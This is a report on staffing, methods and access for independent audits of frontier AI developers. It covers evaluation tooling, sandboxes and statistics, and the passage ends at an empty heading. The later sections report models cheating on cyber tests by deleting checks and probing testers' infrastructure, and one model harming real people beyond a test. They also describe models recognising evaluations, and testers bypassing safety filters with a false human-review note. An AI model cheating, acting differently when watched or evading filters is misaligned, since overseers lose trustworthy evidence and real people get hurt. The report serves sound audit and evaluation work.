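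METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus its leaders and policy team, so the total may now be slightly higher. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a charity database, lists revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million for 2025. But GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists the same revenue for fiscal year 2024, so Impala's figures may be from an earlier year.

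Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a $13 million goal, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. These staff don't directly add auditing capacity, because AVERI doesn't perform audits.

Staffing figures for the other organisations are less complete. Full headcounts are hard to find for Apollo Research and for Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how models behave, though Apollo has at least the six people it is placing at OpenAI. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including many lawyers, economists and policy specialists who don't test models. Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the body that became the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), enough for a few dozen specialists at most.

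The technical staff might total around 200 people, but most of them spend their time on research or on advising governments, so far fewer are available for the 50 to 100 person-years of auditing. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* says that any expansion into auditing depends partly on whether METR can hire without taking people away from its top priority, developing the science of evaluation. A developer presumably could not hire government testers for its Illinois audit either. The total would also count some capacity twice, since METR provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office under contract.

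Specialisation further reduces the number of suitable auditors. METR concentrates on the risk that developers lose control of their systems, so its staff can't replace biologists. Auditing organisations also need people to protect their own systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models, and in May others probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

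The count also leaves out specialists at Accenture, SecureBio, the large accounting firms and network security testing companies who could do part of an audit. Developers employ far more people with the right technical skills than all the evaluators combined.

Irwin reports that six METR staff are working inside Anthropic. Placing a team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, one more than METR employed in August. Probably very few people could lead an audit of a whole company, though these headcounts don't measure that.

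### What specialists cost

In 2024, METR advertised salaries of $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. By 2026, its range for researchers (*Member of Technical Staff*) was $286,000 to $503,000, and its range for security engineers (*Platform Engineer, Application Security*) was higher, at $328,000 to $579,000.

Given these salaries, a budget of $300,000 a year for each auditor, including benefits, office costs and computing, looks too low. AVERI's goal of $13 million for 14 people over two years comes to about $464,000 per person per year. At $500,000 each, 50 to 100 person-years would cost $25 million to $50 million annually, roughly two to four times METR's reported revenue. Large developers could still pay this easily, but non-profits that refuse their money would find it much harder.

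Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, said in the Business Insider interview that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. She would like the team to be many times larger. Elsewhere, Barnes has written that fundraising does limit recruitment to some degree, because pay at AI companies has risen so fast. Higher salaries would attract more people from developers, but would do little in the short run to increase the number of people with the necessary skills.

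### Six ways to add auditors

Some recruitment routes create new auditors, while others move existing experts out of other useful jobs. Apart from the METR salaries, the times and costs below are rough estimates, because hardly anyone has trained frontier auditors in large numbers.

| Route | Time before useful work | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire from developers | 1–3 months | $286,000–$503,000 in salary at METR's rates | Ties to former employers; few will take a pay cut |
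| Retrain accountants and security assessors | 6–12 months | Perhaps $100,000–$200,000 each in training and lost work | May not recognise a weak model test |
| Use part-time academics | 1–3 months | A share of a university salary | Limited hours, often at the wrong time of year |
| Arrange secondments | Weeks | The person's normal salary | The lending organisation loses an expert |
| Run fellowships | 1–2 years, including a first job | Perhaps $50,000–$100,000 each | Produces juniors who need supervision |
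| Combine several firms | 1–3 months | Each firm's fees, plus coordination | Adds no people; findings can fall between firms |

Hiring from developers is the fastest way to get people who understand frontier models, but it creates conflicts of interest. To limit these, Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. American non-profits that qualify as research organisations can sponsor foreign specialists for H-1B work visas outside the annual cap, which gives them an advantage over commercial firms. METR offered such sponsorship in a 2024 job advert.

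Retraining people from other professions is the approach most likely to produce auditors in large numbers. Accountants and security assessors already know how to plan an engagement, keep evidence and resist a client's pressure. They need enough practice with models to know when to consult a machine-learning researcher, but they don't need to become one. A sensible course would have them run a simple evaluation, find a way to make it fail and explain why the first result was misleading. After six months, most of them could probably examine a developer's governance and internal controls, but few could judge how well an evaluation had elicited a model's capabilities.

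Academics are best suited to narrow questions, such as whether a sample of test logs is large enough. Universities can also train auditors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people are both asking the technical and governance questions that audits raise and able to answer them. His courses teach some of the necessary skills.

In a secondment, an organisation lends an employee to another for a fixed period. A cybersecurity firm might lend an assessor to METR for one audit, and the assessor would return with an understanding of model evaluations. Secondments are an inexpensive way to train auditors, but a secondee from a developer should not work on an audit of that developer or a close competitor.

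MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, reported in 2025 that about 80 per cent of those who had completed it before that year were working on AI safety. That is a good placement record, but MATS selects strong applicants, some of whom would have found such jobs anyway. The figure also measures employment in research, so it is weak evidence that fellows could audit a company.

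### Teams from several firms

The most realistic way to staff the first Illinois audits is for firms to work together. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an organisation without the necessary breadth of expertise subcontract or join a consortium, and Apollo Research has suggested leaving security audits to cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies.

For example, an evaluation non-profit might lead an audit and supply five people to test the models. An accounting firm could provide three people to examine governance and controls, while a security company could provide three specialists and a biosecurity organisation two. A statistician, a hardware specialist and a lawyer might each work a few weeks. No firm would have to build the entire team, and several could begin in 2027 with existing staff.

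Besides a contract with each firm, the lead auditor needs the authority to reject a subcontractor's work and have it redone. Every specialist should be able to see findings from the other parts of the audit, subject to security rules, and the team should meet to check for abstraction errors before it writes any conclusions.

Consortia could still hide the shortage of experts. If six consortia all name the same two biosecurity experts in their bids, each team will look complete. Developers and regulators should ask each consortium to name its experts and say how many hours each expert has promised elsewhere.

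### How public bodies compete for staff

Governments can't match METR's salaries, let alone a developer's. AISI's technical job adverts in 2025 mostly offered £65,000 to £145,000, with an allowance for technical skills on top of the ordinary civil service rate. Even the top of that range is well below METR's lowest researcher salary. In the United States, a legal cap kept most federal salaries below about $195,000 in 2025.

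Britain has nevertheless recruited well. UK AISI lists a chief technology officer who led OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It attributes part of its appeal to an unusual structure within government that lets it "operate like a startup", and in job adverts it stresses its direct line to the prime minister's office. It can also offer technical staff influence and national security work that private employers can't. Other countries might not be able to copy this success because the pool of specialists is so small.

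US federal agencies can get around some federal pay rules by borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. It lets them bring in people from universities and some non-profits for up to two years, with a possible extension, and reimburse their employers. CAISI could use this power to obtain specialists who would not apply for a permanent federal job. The EU can pay for outside expertise. The AI Office has a contract with METR, for example, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

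However, borrowed experts eventually leave and take what they have learned with them. A public body that relies on contractors still needs enough permanent specialists to recognise poor work. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were drafting a federal bill under which the government would do some auditing while private capacity grew. This could help fill the gap, but the government would compete with private auditors for the same people.

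### From novice to lead auditor

A new auditor with a technical degree or a few years in a related job could probably become a lead auditor in four to six years. Accountancy is a rough guide to how much supervised practice this takes. In England, a trainee chartered accountant must complete at least 450 days of work experience just to qualify at the start of their career.

Selection should test candidates on the work they would do as auditors. According to METR's *Careers*, METR uses some combination of a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and a paid work trial of about two days. An audit firm could also give candidates a file of inconsistent records and have them say what they would ask the developer next.

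For the first six months, the trainee reruns old evaluations whose answers the supervisor already knows, reads transcripts of the model's attempts, and keeps the evidence log on a real audit. The supervisor checks all of this work. A trainee who mistakes a crash in the test software for a failure by the model is not ready to move on. AI systems may take over much of this junior work, so firms may have to reserve some of it for training.

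Over the next 18 months or so, the auditor is responsible for small parts of live audits, such as one family of cyber tests or one set of interviews, and a senior colleague reviews each conclusion before the developer sees it. The work should cover at least two developers, or the auditor may mistake one company's habits for good practice. Signs that an auditor was promoted too early include accepting an explanation without asking for the record behind it and writing "the model cannot" when the tests support only "we did not find".

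In the third and fourth years, the auditor runs a whole part of an audit and reviews other people's work. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a job advert for research team managers, asks for someone who can evaluate work on a range of problems and catch mistakes early. An audit manager needs the same abilities. Someone who reviews only the parts they understand, or learns of errors mainly from the developer, was promoted too early.

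A future lead should then run one complete audit jointly with an experienced lead, and a second with an experienced reviewer who can delay the report. The hardest skill at this stage is deciding how much a deviation matters when the specialists disagree. The firm should put someone more senior in charge if findings become milder after each meeting with the developer without new evidence, or if specialists stop raising doubts with the lead.

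Almost no experienced leads are available to supervise trainees on this path. A novice who starts in January 2027 would be ready in 2031 at the earliest, three years after the Illinois duty begins. The first leads will therefore have to be mid-career people who already have half the skills. A senior evaluator could share the lead with a senior financial or security auditor, and either could block a conclusion. They could learn each other's work during a trial audit in 2027. Six simultaneous audits would need 12 such people. Each pair could also take two or three trainees, who would otherwise have nowhere to practise before 2028.

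## Building the tools and methods of measurement

A trial audit in 2027 would give new auditors practice, but they need tools before they can start. Much of the software is free, because government institutes and non-profits publish what they build. Test questions that no model has been trained on are costly, and so are experts who attempt the same tasks for comparison. Auditors then have to work out how much they can conclude from a score, which is harder when a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

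### The evaluation framework

An evaluation framework is software that gives tasks to a model, records what the model does and marks the results. One widely used framework, AISI's *Inspect*, has been open source since 2024 and splits an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the tasks and their correct answers. The solver controls how the model attempts the tasks, including the prompt and any tools, and the scorer marks the results. An auditor who thinks a developer's prompt was too weak can replace the solver without changing the tasks or the marking.

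UK AISI says that a companion collection to Inspect contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build.

Without a shared framework, each auditor writes its own test software. If an auditor's score differs from the developer's, nobody knows whether the cause is the model or a bug. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published a guide for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide recommends recording the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and every setting. The serving company matters because some providers run a compressed or misconfigured copy of a model,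 which may perform worse than the original. An auditor can catch this by first running a few tasks and comparing the scores with published ones.

If the developer and the auditor both use the Inspect framework, a fault in it could affect both their results in the same way. Marking a sample of answers by hand is an easy precaution.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where a model can run code without affecting anything outside it. Many frontier tests need one because the model works as an agent, taking a long series of actions by itself. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that Inspect supports Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox, three common systems for isolating software. UK AISI built its own sandboxing tools because existing ones were too restrictive. Some let an agent run Python code but not use the internet or a file system, so tests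 that used them would underestimate a capable model's hacking ability.

A sandbox that is too loose can hurt people. In the four incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In a separate incident in the summer of 2026, UK AISI's testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

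UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of the tests. A new audit firm should have these protections before its first cyber test. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) also recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown and using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and warns against relying on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain an agent.

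### Private test sets

If a model was trained on a test's questions, its score partly measures memory. Test writers can guard against this by putting a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of the test set. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, at least one of those files was almost certainly in its training data.

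The check misses some leaks, such as when someone copies the questions into a blog post without the marker. An auditor should also write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores. A model that gets 80 per cent on the old questions and 60 per cent on the new ones has probably seen some of the old ones, provided there are enough questions to rule out chance.

The best way to keep test questions out of a model's training data is not to publish them. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a security firm's private suite of cyber tasks, which experts designed to avoid overlap with public challenges. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark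 Performance*, the programme begins with models that handle both images and text.

An auditor who runs a private test question on a developer's servers exposes it to the developer, unless the two sides use a technique that hides the prompts, as in the 2026 pilot with Google. Without such a technique, the auditor should assume the question is no longer secret and budget for replacements every year.

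### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a test run, including the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its actions. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts and found problems including refusals and faulty tools. A pass rate can't show why a model failed, because a model that refuses or whose tools crash gets the same zero as one that lacks the ability.

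A passing result can also mislead if the model cheated. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests. One model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Simpler ways to cheat include searching for the answers online and deleting the checks that a program fails.

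People can't read thousands of transcripts that are each dozens of pages long, so evaluators use AI models to search them. Tools for this include Inspect Scout and Transect, both from UK AISI, and Docent, from Transluce. The Network recommends comparing the search model's judgements with human judgements on a representative sample of transcripts. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the search model catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. People will then have to read 244 flagged transcripts to find the 45 that involve cheating, and the model will have missed the other five.

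The auditor also has to make sure it has all the transcripts, just as a financial auditor has to check that no invoices are missing from a file. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, and found them only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

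### Human baselines

Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether a model's score of 10 per cent on a very difficult test is alarming or trivial. Evaluators get a baseline by having people with known expertise attempt the same tasks under similar conditions.

The time people need to complete a task can also be used to measure its difficulty. UK AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time an expert would need. The longest task in its suite takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the upper ends of their error bars became very large and the suite could not measure how capable they were.

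Calibrating longer tasks against human experts is expensive. If three experts at $100 an hour each attempt ten 12-hour tasks, the baseline costs $36,000, and three people are too few to show how much experts vary. Comparing the human's spending with the agent's also requires expressing both in the same units, such as dollars (METR, 2026).

### How much a score proves

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, or 60 per cent. If the tasks are independent samples from a larger pool of similar tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent error bar is 1.96 times that, about 7 points either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 67 per cent. If the developer has promised to add safeguards at 65 per cent, this test can't show that the model is below the threshold.

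Safety tests often produce no failures at all. The same formula then gives an error bar of zero, which understates the uncertainty. A better method is to find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time. If a safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A clean result therefore still allows a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

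| Independent tasks or trials | Error bar on a 60% score | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | 5.8% |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | 1.5% |
| 300 | ±5.5 points | 1.0% |
| 800 | ±3.4 points | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 points | 0.1% |

A safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time would fail about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that real attempts resemble the trials used to measure the failure rate, but a determined attacker keeps looking for a prompt that works and then reuses it, rather than picking prompts at random.

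Comparing two models takes many more tasks. Suppose their true success rates are 60 and 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs about 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05², or roughly 1,470 tasks for each model. The 7.85 comes from the significance level and the chance of detection. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed. If one model succeeds where the other fails on 20 per cent of the tasks, about 620 tasks are enough.

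A test that uses a separate set of 200 tasks for each model would miss a real five-point difference between two models about four times in five. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small test is therefore weak evidence that a new model is at least as safe as an earlier one, which matters for the EU's exemption from external evaluation.

### When the formulas mislead

All of these formulas assume independent tasks, but tasks often come in groups. If 200 cyber tasks consist of five tasks on each of 40 simulated networks, a model that does well on one task will tend to do well on the other four on the same network. With groups of size m and a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the 200 tasks provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the error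 bar grows from 7 points to about 12.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent trials is a similar mistake. Suppose an auditor runs 20 tasks ten times each, and the model always solves ten of them and never solves the other ten. Counting the runs as 200 independent trials gives a score of 50 per cent, plus or minus 7 points. That score is almost exact for those 20 tasks, but as an estimate for similar tasks in general, its margin of error is about 22 points, because the auditor has sampled only 20 tasks.

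NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Future Ethics' summary of the report lists confusing the two as a common fault in AI evaluation, along with using error bars that don't match the quantity reported. An audit usually needs generalised accuracy, because its readers care about how the model would handle tasks outside the test.

The report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which are common in biostatistics and educational testing. These separate variation between questions from variation between an AI model's repeated answers to the same question. NIST tried them on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. They also estimate how hard each question is, which can help an auditor find faulty questions. But as ExecutiveGov notes, the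 advantage depends on specifying the statistical model correctly, so the audit team will need its statistician to do this.

A companion document, AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, including how to choose and run them. CAISI published an initial draft and took comments until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's July guide still linked to that draft, so anyone who cites AI 800-2 in an audit should check for a newer version.

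Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on research into the reliability of AI agents. An average score can hide differences in reliability. One model might solve the same 60 per cent of tasks every time, while another has a 60 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. The second model has a 99 per cent chance of solving a given task at least once in five independent attempts. A customer would probably prefer the first model because it is predictable, but an attacker who can retry freely would prefer the second.

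### Does the test measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Adding more tasks to a test doesn't make up for a lack of it. For example, a developer might promise to act if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and then test the model with multiple-choice questions on virology. A high score shows that the model knows some virology, but not that it can explain a procedure to a beginner or that the beginner could then carry it out. A low score doesn't rule out the risk, because a model that does badly on the questions might still be good at working out why an experiment failed.

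A human uplift study would give more direct evidence. It compares people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, an internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, so auditors will often have to rely on an exam and justify what they infer from it. The Network advises evaluators to first define precisely what they want to measure, then explain why the tasks represent it and admit what they have left out. It also warns that automatic marking can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily mark. Auditors should write down in advance what score would change their conclusion, because it is easy to find reasons to dismiss a result after seeing it.

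A model's score on one set of tasks may not predict its score on others. If a model answers 60 per cent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can make statistical predictions only about similar questions from the same source, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains.

### How much effort is enough?

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so the developer may release it without safeguards it needs. Developers also have little commercial reason to improve elicitation, since a higher score can only bring more restrictions.

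A model's test results can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours until the testers let it use at least 30 million tokens. An auditor who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of the models could do it. Low limits lead auditors to underestimate models most on the longest tasks, which are often the most dangerous. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens also increased success on software tasks by about 25 per cent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

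A model's score may keep rising as its computing budget grows. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget brought a similar gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. An auditor who reports that a model failed should therefore state the budget. The auditor can also double the budget on a sample of tasks. If the score rises, the auditor can't treat the original score as the model's limit.

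The computing itself may be fairly cheap. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a secondhand summary of an earlier study by UK AISI and Irregular, says a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. If that is right, ten runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, much less than the human baseline for a handful of long tasks. Prices for the newest models may differ.

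Besides spending tokens, testers put effort into the prompts. Trying many prompts creates its own error, because the one that scores best on a set of questions may have done so by chance. The Network therefore suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that the testers don't look at until the final run.

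Tuning on some of the tasks leaves fewer for the final run, which makes the score less precise. If an auditor has 200 tasks and keeps 50 for the final run, the margin of error on a 60 per cent score is almost 14 points, compared with 7 if all 200 were used. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an auditor with only 200 tasks would do better to tune on fewer of them or write more.

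### Joint tests by national institutes

Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results because they made different choices about prompts, tools or budgets. National AI institutes have been running tests together partly to find out which choices matter. In an exercise that UK AISI described in July 2025, Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and the UK led tests of hacking. The organisers cared more about the methods than the scores because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could have large effects.

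*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the hacking tests in detail. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-source models on two public sets of tasks, Cybench and Intercode. The three testers agreed on the same tools, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then varied settings such as the token limit. They also read transcripts to see how the models failed, and used HiBayES, UK AISI's statistical software for grouped results. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis.

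Joint testing has continued. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a shared assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The Network met in Seoul that month to continue its work on best practice.

Audit firms could borrow the method. Before the first Illinois audits, several of them could test the same open-weight model without conferring and then compare results. A firm whose score was far from the others would have to find out why, and would do so before a developer's legal compliance depended on its work. Agreement would be less informative, because all the firms might have used the same weak prompts. (A stronger check would be to plant known problems and see who finds them.)

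The published guidance leaves out much of what an audit needs. The Network's guide covers automatically marked tests, but excludes red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one automated assessment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes its recent testing of models before release. In 96 per cent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The two percentages come from different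 tests, so they don't measure a trend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

Auditors need to know whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how large the changes were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

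Models also react to who seems to be asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, a quarter of them well-known people in AI. They supplied each identity much as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passes on the user's email address. When the user appeared to be one of the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. The largest effects came from a few individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion.

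The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Most of the newest models rarely mentioned the user's identity or the possibility of a test in their reasoning, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would miss the effect.

The average effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues don't consider them obviously harmful. The study also measured reactions to a person, not suspicion of a test. Still, it gives auditors a practical reason not to log in under their own names. Many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they may miss behaviour that depends on a real identity. The test environment can also reveal who the auditor is. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name, who one of the human operators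 was, and when the institute had done some of its research.

### What auditors can still conclude

Evaluation awareness doesn't weaken every kind of result equally.

| Result of a test | How awareness might have affected it | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes a dangerous task without cheating | It may have held back | The model can do at least this |
| The model fails a dangerous task | It may have failed on purpose | It did not succeed with this budget and these methods |
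| The model does something harmful | It may have treated the victims as simulated | Evidence of a real problem |
| The model behaves well | It may have behaved well because of the test | No harmful behaviour in these scenarios |

The row on harmful behaviour is the most contentious, because a developer can argue that its model knew nobody would get hurt. After UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. That seems right, since the people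 in the original incident were real.

Good behaviour is much harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test. UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness affected the result.

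Auditors can partly measure how signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by running each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as they can make it. Detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 5 to 10 per cent would take about 430 independent scenarios in each version. If the rates differ, the model's behaviour depends on those signs. If they don't, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

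Another approach is to look at what the model does in ordinary use. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that a random sample of real conversations can't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right. Real use rarely includes the extreme situations that an auditor most needs to examine, but a model may recognise an artificial version of them. A thorough audit therefore needs evidence from both real use and artificial tests, and the developer holds the records of real use.

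## Arranging secure access to models, records and staff

Developers hold nearly all the evidence an auditor needs, from records of real use to model weights. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An auditor who wants more than the developer first offers should be able to explain what each additional item is for.

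### What auditors ask to see

| Request | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The model with its safeguards on | Can an attacker get dangerous help from the product that customers use? |
| The same model with its safeguards off | What could the model do if the safeguards failed or someone stole it? |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written working) | Did the model fail for lack of ability, or did it refuse, cheat or suspect a test? |
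| Weights, or an interface for retraining | Does the model have abilities that prompts don't bring out? |
| Training logs | Did the developer test the version it released? |
| Incident reports and logs of real use | What has gone wrong outside tests, and how did the developer respond? |
| Decision records | Who approved the release, and what did they know at the time? |
| Interviews with staff | Do the records match what happened, and are any missing? |

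Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave government testers: models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, early versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, internal documents on known weaknesses, and the score that the filters gave each message. With the scores, a tester can tell when a change of wording has brought a blocked request closer to getting through and keep going in that direction, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only that the request failed.

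Anthropic reports that the testers could get past the filters entirely by adding a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful requests with a code that worked so generally that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. The partnership reflects well on Anthropic, so its account may be biased, but few companies would invent the detail about the false note.

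### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only prompt a model sees individual successes and failures but not their causes. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who doesn't know why a failure happened can't tell how widely it occurs. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately, and so may not know whether a chatbot's refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably reveal the cause, because its explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

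An auditor with a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and use a search program to follow the most promising changes, while an auditor limited to prompts has to guess which changes to try. An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model, which can bring back an ability that safety training had only suppressed.

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to the training methods and data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. For an audit of a whole company, this may matter more than access to the weights, because auditors probably couldn't tell from the weights that training had continued after the safety tests.

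Their argument is most convincing for findings that a model lacks some ability, since prompts alone can be enough to show that it has one. It is less clear how much auditors can learn by looking inside a model, because methods for interpreting its internal activity are still unreliable. Experiments with planted problems have begun to measure how much the extra access helps. Giving auditors more documents doesn't automatically help either. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. That is an exaggeration, because software can search a million documents, but auditors still need staff to tell them what was never written down.

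### What developers fear

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Each extra copy is another that could be stolen, and an evaluation non-profit is probably easier to break into than a frontier developer. In May 2026, METR had a near-miss involving an access point it had accidentally exposed.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because an evaluator who learns that one company's training method works will still know it when visiting the next company. Anthropic says that information about its computing and training is commercially sensitive, and that other details of its safety work could help malicious actors.

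Brundage and colleagues have a good reply to developers who don't want to let auditors in. They say that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. This doesn't settle what auditors may publish afterwards. Unlike an accountant, who can sign off a company's books without explaining its technology, an auditor reporting on how fast AI is speeding up a company's research has to discuss that research.

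### Five arrangements

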